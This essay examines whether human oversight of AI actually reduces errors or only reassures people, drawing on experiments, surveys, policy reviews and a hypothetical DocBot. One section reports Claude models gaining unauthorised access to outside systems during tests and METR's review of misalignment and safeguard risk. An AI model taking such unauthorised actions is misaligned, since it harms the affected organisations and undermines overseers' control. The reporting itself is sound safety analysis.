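The equation doesn't fit the last row. It predicts one of the largest errors at full control, where people reportedly made none, and no choice of m and b within the usual limits fixes this while still predicting the underestimate at 85%. Perhaps a click that works every time leaves so little doubt that people stop relying on their initial guess. In that case b is not constant, and the equation applies only when control is partial or hard to detect. A click that never works should be just as easy to recognise, unless the screen sometimes changes for other reasons.

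Reasonable people make these errors when their evidence is patchy, because they do well to stay fairly close to a sensible starting guess. The same pattern appears when people judge their own performance. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that people overestimate how well they have done on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that this pattern follows whenever estimates and actual performance are imperfectly correlated.

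Francesca Gino co-wrote the 2011 paper, *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, and journals have retracted several of her other papers over doubts about their data, though she denies wrongdoing. This led some of her co-authors to document who had collected the data in their joint work. On the paper's Many Co-Authors page, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for the three studies and that he never had access to the raw data. Moore therefore cannot vouch for the data, but this is not evidence that anything is wrong with them.

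Moore also reported in April 2024 that a direct replication of Study 2 had largely reproduced the original results, and that its preregistration, data and code are public. This replication is the best reason to keep using the finding. But Moore co-wrote the original paper, "largely" allows for some differences, and Moore mentions no replication of the other two studies. The direction of the errors therefore deserves more confidence than their size or the accuracy at full control.

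### From simple tasks to AI

All these experiments concern people's own control in simple tasks with an obvious result. But when a doctor reviews DocBot's treatment plans, the doctor's skill makes some difference, and the results may take months to appear. Clark and Wohl make a similar distinction within gambling. Poker players and sports bettors overrate their skill, but since skill does affect their results, their sense of control is exaggerated and not wholly illusory. The experiments with partial control are therefore closer to human oversight than the lotteries are.

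The findings on choice give little reason to think that merely offering users a menu of settings will make them overestimate their influence over an AI system. People are more willing to use algorithms they can adjust, but their adjustments do change the output, so this preference need not involve an illusion of control.

People are more likely to overestimate their control when success is frequent. If DocBot is right nine times out of ten, a doctor who approves every plan will see a good result after nine in ten approvals. This meets both parts of the control heuristic, since the doctor intended the patient to recover and the recovery followed the approval. To discover that the approvals contributed nothing, the doctor would need to see the results of plans that nobody reviewed, just as the person with the button would have to stop pressing it. No experiment described here tested this with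 an AI system, but the conditions match those in which people misjudge whether a button controls a light.

The calibration model applies less directly here, because its predictions depend on m, the starting guess, and nobody has measured m for people who supervise AI. A doctor who catches 85% of DocBot's errors would underestimate that rate if her starting guess were 50%. But professional confidence could lead her to assume that a competent reviewer catches about 90%, and she would then overestimate her own rate.

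Patients resemble Langer's participants even less. They do not choose the plan, press the button or practise the task, so any control they perceive is exercised through their doctor. Whether they would overestimate that control depends on why the illusion arises, and Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control* contrasts two explanations. If people exaggerate their control to protect their self-esteem, patients have little reason to exaggerate their doctor's. If the illusion comes from noticing how often an action and a good outcome coincide, it should affect people who only watch as much as those who act.

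Patients may also believe in the doctor's control because the hospital tells them about it. An experiment that Clark and Wohl describe shows how much such information can matter. Patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. The researchers gave some of them a dial and told them it could reduce the amount of gas. These patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing.

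## How a human in the process raises trust in AI

Some people can change an AI system's output themselves, while others only know that a doctor or an official can. Researchers know more about people who can make the change themselves, because a forecasting task lets researchers measure trust and accuracy in the same experiment.

### Users who can adjust a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile at which each of 20 American high-school students had scored in a maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had beaten 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about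 each student, such as the student's favourite subject, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

Of the participants who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

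The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Participants can't have been thinking mainly about accuracy, since a change of two percentiles does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. They also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by an average of 5 percentiles with a limit of 10 and 1.3 with a limit of 2. Dietvorst and colleagues only tested limits from 2 to 10, so a purely symbolic change might work less well.

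Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors. They were no better at forecasting, but more of them used the model, which was better at it than they were. Another of the experiments gives an idea of the amounts. People who forecast alone were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, people who followed the model exactly by 18.2, and people who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. With the shares from the first experiment, the average error is roughly

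model fixed: 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.5

model adjustable: 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 ≈ 19.5

This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines two experiments and people chose their own method. By this estimate, their adjustments would have to add more than three and a half percentiles to the model's error before the option to adjust made results worse overall. A small amount of control can therefore improve results even if people use it badly.

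Letting people change a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it without making their forecasts more accurate. When 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, the option to change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount raised the share using it from 47% to 77%, but accuracy did not improve. Some people changed the model's forecasts too much, and those who chose not to use the model were particularly poor forecasters. Limiting the size of each change kept people's forecasts close to the model's and did not affect how willing they were to use it.

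Control also affected how people reacted to mistakes. In the last experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people a method for making their first ten forecasts, then told them how far off they had been. People who had to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. Those who could adjust the forecasts freely did not, even though their forecasts were, if anything, slightly worse. For the next round, 30% of those who had been free to adjust chose to follow the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues count this tolerance of mistakes as a benefit, which it is when the model is good, but it would also keep people using a bad model after seeing evidence that it performs poorly.

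### When the alternative is just as good

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same test-score task but let its 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, choose between recommendations from the algorithm and from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that never differed by more than two percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. One group handed the decision over completely, while the other could change any recommendation by any amount.

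Participants who handed the decision over preferred the algorithm in 66% of their choices, and being allowed to adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points. It also slightly raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted, from 41 to 48 out of 100, whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or from a person. But the predictions got slightly worse, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

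The two studies fit together better than their conclusions suggest. Letting people adjust an algorithm has two effects on the average error:

change in error = error added by adjusting − error saved by switching

The gain in accuracy from switching is the extra share of people who use the algorithm, multiplied by how much more accurate it is than what they would have used instead. With the figures from Dietvorst and colleagues, this is about 0.44 × 6.3, or 2.8 percentiles. In the Zurich experiment the gain is zero, however many people switch, because the alternative was just as accurate. That leaves only the effect of people's adjustments, which reduced accuracy when there was no cap on them.

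The alternatives to the algorithm also help to explain why control affected people's choices so differently. Dietvorst's participants had to give up their own judgment to use the model, and people tend to value their own judgment above advice. Sele and Chugunova removed this obstacle by having participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's. Much of the aversion Dietvorst found may therefore have been attachment to one's own opinion, which people can keep if they are allowed to adjust the model's estimate. The Zurich participants were also unusually friendly to technology, and 66% already chose the algorithm, which left less room for an increase.

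The most worrying result is that participants failed as a safeguard against large mistakes. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did change one, they moved it less (9.6 percentiles, against 11.3). It is hard to see how they could have succeeded, since they had the same nine facts as the algorithm and never learned the right answers, so a badly wrong recommendation need not have looked odd. Reviewers who have information the system lacks are in a better position. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors but their small ones did not. There is separate evidence on how well reviewers do in practice.

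### Controls that do nothing

In both studies, the adjustments actually changed the forecasts. To test whether the feeling of control is enough by itself, researchers need settings that don't work. Vaccaro and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether the settings worked or had only random effects. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

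A feed has no correct order, so its users could hardly check whether a setting had done anything. Satisfaction with a feed also differs from trust in a system that might hurt someone. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) measured trust directly, using a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some participants corrected the boxes, while others only marked whether the system had named the object correctly. The researchers also led some participants to believe that the system was learning from them, although it never changed.

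This false belief had no detectable effect on trust or on how accurate people thought the system was. Correcting the boxes lowered both. In two further experiments, the system sorted texts by topic and participants adjusted its list of the most relevant words, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. These corrections did not lower trust, and people thought the system was getting more accurate, whereas in the picture task they had thought it was getting less accurate. Its real accuracy was constant in both tasks.

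So a useless control does not always reassure people. Someone who has to fix a misplaced box can see the mistake, while someone who moves a slider on a feed just sees more posts and can interpret them in almost any way. Many safety settings are probably more like the slider, because a user who turns one on rarely learns what it prevented. This is an argument by analogy, though, and neither experiment involved a system that people thought was dangerous.

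### Why people want someone else to supervise

Patients and benefit claimants usually have no slider. They have vicarious control, if any, and their reasons for valuing it vary.

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people pairs of invented AI products and asked which they would trust more and why. The roughly 3,000 written answers contain several different reasons, though Inie deliberately gives few counts. Some respondents trusted a system more if any human was involved, while others wanted an expert. One rightly considered the supervisor's ability, preferring a legal research tool for lawyers to a similar tool for jurors because a lawyer could check its facts and a juror wouldn't know how to question it.

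When choosing between a self-driving truck and a self-driving bus, many people who favoured the bus assumed that it would have a driver, although the description didn't mention one. They assumed a human would be supervising even without a misleading cue such as a signature or a button.

Correcting errors is only one of the things people may expect from a supervisor, and the others depend on effectiveness in different ways.

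| What people may expect | What the supervisor needs | Does it require catching the system's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of errors | The ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones | Yes, and without spoiling too many right ones |
| Empathy | Attention to the person, and freedom to depart from the standard answer | Only where an unusual case needs a different decision |
| An explanation | An understanding of how the system reached its result | No |
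| An appeal | The power and willingness to change a decision | No, the person affected can point out the error |
| Someone to hold accountable | A duty to answer for the result | No |

A doctor who misses most of DocBot's errors can still comfort a patient, explain a plan and take the blame for it. A patient who trusts BetterTogether for these reasons isn't making a mistake about safety. An appeal may even reduce harm if the patient notices the error in time to reverse it. People go wrong when they infer one quality from another, such as when a patient concludes from a clear and kind explanation that the doctor has checked the plan. An explanation can also be empty, because a doctor who doesn't understand why DocBot chose a drug can usually think of a plausible reason.

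Accountability is the weakest of these as evidence of safety. It may give the supervisor a reason to be careful, but it is just as comforting when the supervisor lacks the time or information to be careful.

### Patients whose doctors use AI

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, on how much a doctor's presence reassures patients. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7. In some versions the AI system only highlighted features in images of the eye, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI output together with the images or reached an independent assessment first.

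| How the doctor used AI | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Highlighted features, alongside the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| Suggested diagnosis, alongside the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Highlighted features, after the doctor's own assessment | not tested | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis, after the doctor's own assessment | not tested | 5.35 |

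The doctor made the final decision in every version, but that was not enough to secure these participants' trust. They trusted the decision least when a machine's diagnosis could have influenced the doctor, and this loss of trust disappeared when the doctor judged first. In their written comments, many worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI system, and some asked for the doctor to judge first, which the second experiment later tested.

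This is more discerning than trusting any process that includes a human. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is a sensible sign to look for, since Schaffernak cites research in which it made people less likely to follow wrong advice. It isn't proof, though, because a doctor can write down an opinion and drop it as soon as the AI's advice differs, and the patient would see the same reassuring sequence.

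Trust had little effect on whether people said they would follow the advice. In the first experiment, their willingness did not differ reliably between the versions. In the second, it ranged from 5.38 to 5.89 and was again lowest when the doctor saw the AI diagnosis alongside the images. Every story ended with a worrying finding that needed action, so following the advice may have seemed safer even to people with doubts. The participants were also young, averaging about 25, and were only imagining an illness. In the first survey, 95 of the 625 people who answered could not say afterwards how the doctor had used AI. Schaffernak excluded them from the main analysis, but real patients may well miss such details too.

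A larger study seems to point the other way. Reis and colleagues, writing in Nature Medicine in 2024, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice labeled as coming from a physician, an AI system, or a physician working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, with or without a physician.

This contradicts the claim that a human supervisor makes AI as trustworthy as an ordinary doctor, but not the claim that people trust supervised AI more than AI alone. People can trust a doctor with AI less than a doctor alone and still trust that doctor more than AI alone. Schaffernak mentions earlier work in which people trusted a doctor alone most, a doctor with AI less, and AI alone least, although in other studies they trusted a doctor with AI as much as a doctor alone. Which comparison matters depends on the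 patient's real options, and someone choosing between AutoMedica and BetterTogether is comparing supervised AI with AI alone.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Most (81%) wanted to rely on both, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. The preference might also be reasonable, since the question did not specify how accurate the two would be together, and respondents may have assumed that human readers would correct more errors than they introduced.

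### Citizens whose governments use AI

Trust can also rise while people feel they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave about 1,200 people in Britain short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and risk assessments for bail. Some descriptions showed officials doing the work, as they do now. Others showed AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the benefits.

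People who read about AI and its benefits trusted the government more, with average trust rising from 3.21 to 3.71. They also agreed more strongly that the country was losing control over important decisions and that anonymous forces were deciding things for them. That score rose from 4.14 to 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This shows that trust does not depend only on perceived control. People also trust institutions that they expect to work well, and one of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to the benefits promised in the AI description. The descriptions of human officials included no promise of improvement, so it is impossible to tell whether AI itself raised trust or whether any plan for a better service would have done the same. The loss of control may also have lowered trust, but by less than the promised benefits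 raised it.

Other participants read about the same benefits, followed by a warning about the state's growing dependence on AI, the difficulty of challenging its decisions, or its opacity. Each warning raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI.

The warnings about dependence and opacity lowered trust about as much as the warning about appeals, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a right of appeal is worth a great deal of public trust. It also did not test what happens when a government adds a human supervisor. It does show that people's trust in an automated service can fall quickly once they hear that nobody can properly check or reverse its decisions. The job seekers in Poland, whose advisers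 had an override they could seldom use, were given no such description.

### Wanting control and believing in it

Eight in ten American adults think the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called this goal extremely or very important. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people in late September 2026.

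Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI system decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More, but still a minority, would accept AI as an assistant (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all. The researchers used an online sample weighted to match the population, not a random one, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, a human supervisor would evidently not satisfy everyone, since about half of these respondents object to AI in any role.

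People who want human control over AI don't necessarily believe it exists, and may want it because they suspect it doesn't. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Pew's 2026 survey suggests similar doubts about vicarious control. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly. Even so, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed slightly.

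The demand for human control is therefore poor evidence that human oversight has given the public a false sense of safety. At the national level, Americans seem more sceptical than reassured. But a person can doubt Congress and still trust the radiologist who signs their scan, just as some of Inie's respondents put a driver on the driverless bus. False reassurance is a belief about a particular supervisor, so to detect it a pollster would have to ask patients what share of the machine's errors they expect the doctor to catch, and compare their answers with the share the doctor actually catches.

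Sele and Chugunova asked participants in an experiment whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, even though participants' adjustments had just made an algorithm's predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova see two possible explanations. Participants may not have known that the adjustments were reducing accuracy, in which case they wanted human control partly because they overestimated what it achieves. Or they may have been willing to accept somewhat worse decisions to keep a person involved.

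## How governments and companies come to rely on human oversight

A hospital or government agency that has people check an AI system usually keeps records of the checks. Boards and regulators who never watch the checks have to rely on those records. They can come to believe the system is under control even though nobody has measured whether the checks reduce harm.

### How a signature becomes evidence

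Suppose a health ministry requires a doctor to approve every plan that DocBot draws up. BetterTogether changes its software so that no plan takes effect without a doctor's name and the time of approval. At the end of the year, a manager reports that doctors reviewed 100% of plans. The board concludes that the hospital has dealt with the risk of wrong plans, and the ministry lists the hospital as compliant.

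The manager's report is accurate, but the board is mistaken to treat the number of reviews as evidence of how many wrong plans reached patients, which the hospital never counted. Recording a signature takes almost no effort. Counting wrong plans means following patients for months and asking other doctors what the right plan would have been, and the ministry's rule doesn't require it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. They point out that a high approval rate could mean either that the system is very good or that the review is a formality. The paper is a perspective piece and has no data on how common such arrangements are.

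### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. These were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and other documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green grouped them by what the human is supposed to do.

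| Approach | Documents | Example | Main weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's privacy law, the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
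| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Green first finds that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's advice, frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. An override can be right, since a judge may have information the algorithm lacks. But judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to justify.

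The "meaningful" policies try to prevent such failures by asking for reviewers who understand the algorithm, don't depend on it and have the authority to disagree with it. But judges already have that authority, explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and over-reliance persists after training. Green cites one encouraging exception, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Reviewers' performance evidently depends on the task.

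The policies rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. Several require agencies to test an algorithm's accuracy before using it, but Green found none that requires testing the algorithm and its human overseers together. An agency could therefore comply without knowing how often its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors or override it when it is right.

Some European and British guidance does look beyond the reviewer's presence, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Overrides are easy to count, but their number doesn't show whether they help. With DocBot right 90% of the time, and assuming that any change to a wrong plan corrects it, a doctor with catch rate c and false override rate f changes this share of plans:

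0.1 × c + 0.9 × f

A doctor who catches 50% of DocBot's errors and spoils 2% of its good plans changes 6.8% of all plans. A doctor who catches 5% and spoils 7% also changes 6.8%. The first doctor raises accuracy from 90% to 93.2%, while the second lowers it to 84.2%.

### How oversight makes a tool acceptable

Green also finds that these policies legitimise faulty tools, because adding a human reviewer seems to answer objections to a tool without improving it. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The department based this claim about outcomes on a fact about its staff. The study of staff overrides later gave the claim some support, but other agencies have offered the same assurance without such a study.

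In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court required judges to use their discretion and to see a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green sees a contradiction in the ruling. If the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court needed grounds for thinking that judges can tell good scores from bad ones. The ruling is less contradictory than Green suggests, since a score could make no difference to Loomis's sentence and still affect those of other defendants. But Green is right that the court treated judges' discretion as a safeguard without evidence that it corrects the program's errors.

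The finding about legitimacy has weaker support than the one about reviewers' performance. Green read the policies but did not measure whether officials would have rejected the tools without human involvement. *Loomis* comes closest to showing that they would have, because the court made discretion a condition of using COMPAS. The 41 documents are also not a representative sample. Green found them through legal searches, academic writing and news stories, and included ten of them because they concerned controversial tools.

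### Is weak oversight better than none?

Even a poor reviewer may be better than none. A doctor who catches only 5% of DocBot's errors, but spoils one good plan in a thousand, raises accuracy from 90% to 90.4%. Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. He does not propose leaving algorithms to run alone, and he considers it an open question how much oversight could improve with better training and design.

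The case for weak oversight is sound if the agency will use the tool anyway. It is much weaker if the agency adopts the tool only because a person will check it, since the overseen tool must then be compared with what the agency would have done without the tool. If BetterTogether's doctors would be right 80% of the time alone, DocBot with a nearly useless reviewer is still a large improvement. If they would be right 95% of the time, adopting DocBot has made the hospital less safe, even though the review process does slightly more good than harm.

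Green adds that even perfect review would not answer some objections. Opponents of police facial recognition may think the technology would be worse if it worked better, because surveillance would become more effective. Their objection is about rights, so reducing errors would not resolve it.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisations behind it.

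Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers had investigated badly, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

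Blaming the reviewer also protects the belief in oversight. If a police department blames a wrongful arrest on one careless detective, it can discipline him and go on assuming that officers normally catch bad matches, without checking how often other officers miss them.

Companies and agencies that promote algorithms have a similar reason to emphasise human control. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, encouraged staff to override scores when appropriate. This advice is sensible, but it also reassures customers worried about errors, and Northpointe can give it without showing that overrides improve decisions.

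Overseers may accept responsibility for things they can't control. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until something went wrong. Participants then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For three of the four groups, a simulated AI system blocked unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one to choose from. It left the correct action available in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

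Overseers with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, but they were also more accurate. The other three groups did not detectably differ in how responsible they felt or how accurate they were. So the only design that made flights safer also weakened the overseers' sense of responsibility.

People gave these ratings just after a crash that nobody could have prevented, though some may have been thinking of earlier ones. An organisation therefore can't treat a strong sense of responsibility among its overseers as a sign that they have actual control. It is less clear whether people who felt less responsible held the developer or the AI system more responsible instead. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the AI system. Its abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a difference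 between the one-option and six-option groups.

The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake. The experiment also measured how overseers judge themselves, while Elish's concept is about how others judge them. An overseer whose only control is one button may feel blameless and still be the only person named in the accident report.

### Why a bad reviewer can leave a clean record

An organisation records an error only if somebody notices it, and the reviewer is often the person best placed to do so. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each use DocBot for 1,000 patients, and 100 of its plans at each hospital are wrong. Patients or other doctors later discover a fifth of the errors that reviewers miss.

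| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in review | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong plans that reach patients | 50 | 95 |
| Errors discovered later | 10 | 19 |
| Total errors on record | 60 | 24 |

The careless hospital lets through nearly twice as many wrong plans but has fewer than half as many errors on record. A board that looked only at the total would think the careless hospital was safer. Counting only the errors discovered later would rank the hospitals correctly as long as both looked equally hard for them, but a hospital with careless reviewers may not look very hard.

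Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a gap that can grow over time between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence supports. People become more comfortable with the system after each uneventful month, and severe failures may be too rare to correct their overreliance.

### Anthropic's tests and METR's review

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic believed the tests had no connection to the internet, and the models were told so in their instructions, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. As is normal in such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, which made the isolation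 more important.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and disclosed them in July 2026. The search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. For months, then, the lack of known incidents had not been evidence that the tests were isolated.

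In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it had been wrong to make such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

Like the hospital board, Anthropic relied on a description of a safeguard without enough evidence that it was working, although the safeguard in this case was a technical barrier, not a human reviewer. Knowing about the connection would not have been enough protection either. In a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

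People can also be right that a system is safe but wrong about why. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

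Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes several separate arguments for its conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Someone could accept the conclusion because they trust the safeguards, while METR accepts it because the models are not capable enough. To see why the reason matters, write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

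risk = k × m × s

Here k is the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, m is the chance that a model able to do so would try, and s is the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The values below are invented.

| | Someone who trusts the safeguards | Someone who relies on limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| k (able to) | 10% | 1% |
| m (would try) | 10% | 10% |
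| s (safeguards fail) | 5% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if k rises to 100% | 0.5% | 5% |

The optimist and the pessimist about safeguards give the same estimate of the risk today, so a year without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone decide between them. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten once models become more capable. If the pessimist is right, the optimist will be correct about safety for years and then badly wrong, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

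By contrast, Anthropic's belief that its tests were isolated was false, and checking the connection would have exposed the mistake before any harm occurred. A correct belief in safety is harder to question because every safe outcome seems to confirm the reason people give for it.

Limited capabilities may not provide protection for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

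### Reliance that institutions have tested

Airlines also depend on people to supervise automation, and in parts of aviation that reliance rests on much better evidence. Pilots regularly train in simulators, where examiners simulate equipment failures and watch how the crew responds. Flight recorders show what happened even if the crew didn't notice it or is unwilling to discuss it. In the United States, crews can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, which gives them less reason to hide a near miss.

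These practices fill many of the gaps in BetterTogether's records. An examiner who causes a failure knows there is something to catch, so the result is better evidence than a signature. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend that organisations plant errors to see whether reviewers find them, and learn from near misses as well as accidents. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

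The low accident rate of scheduled airlines doesn't show how much of their safety comes from pilots, because aircraft design, maintenance and air traffic control contribute too. A test supports confidence only in the kind of task it covers. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a fault in a new automatic flight-control function. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the many simultaneous alerts that the crews faced.

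## How much a human reviewer reduces error

Boeing in effect guessed that 737 MAX pilots would catch nearly every instance of one particular fault. Hospitals and welfare offices that rely on human reviewers make similar guesses, usually without giving a number. Researchers have found that reviewers' performance varies so much across tasks that no single figure can describe how well human oversight works.

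### When review lowers the error rate

Let e be the share of an AI system's outputs that are wrong, with c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate as before. An answer can be wrong after review because the system was wrong and the reviewer missed it, or because the system was right and the reviewer changed it. Adding the two gives

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is e, so review lowers it only if

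e × c > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils.

Suppose DocBot gets 10% of its plans wrong, and a doctor catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the good plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are wrong, and the doctor corrects 30 of them and misses 70. The doctor also spoils 45 of the 900 good plans. That leaves 115 wrong plans, so review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%. The error rate rises because the 5% false override rate applies to nine times as many plans as the 30% catch rate.

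The same doctor would be useful with a worse system and harmful with a better one.

| DocBot's error rate | Error rate after this doctor's review | False override rate at which this doctor would break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.5% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 5.65% | 0.3% |

When DocBot is wrong only 1% of the time, even a doctor who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than one good plan in 99 for review to reduce errors. Doctors would probably override DocBot less often as it improved, which would lower f, but the remaining errors might be subtler, which would lower c. Review could reduce the error rate by at most one percentage point, and a doctor would have to spend time on every plan.

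### Weighing errors by severity

Weighting each side by the harm involved gives the condition for review to make people safer:

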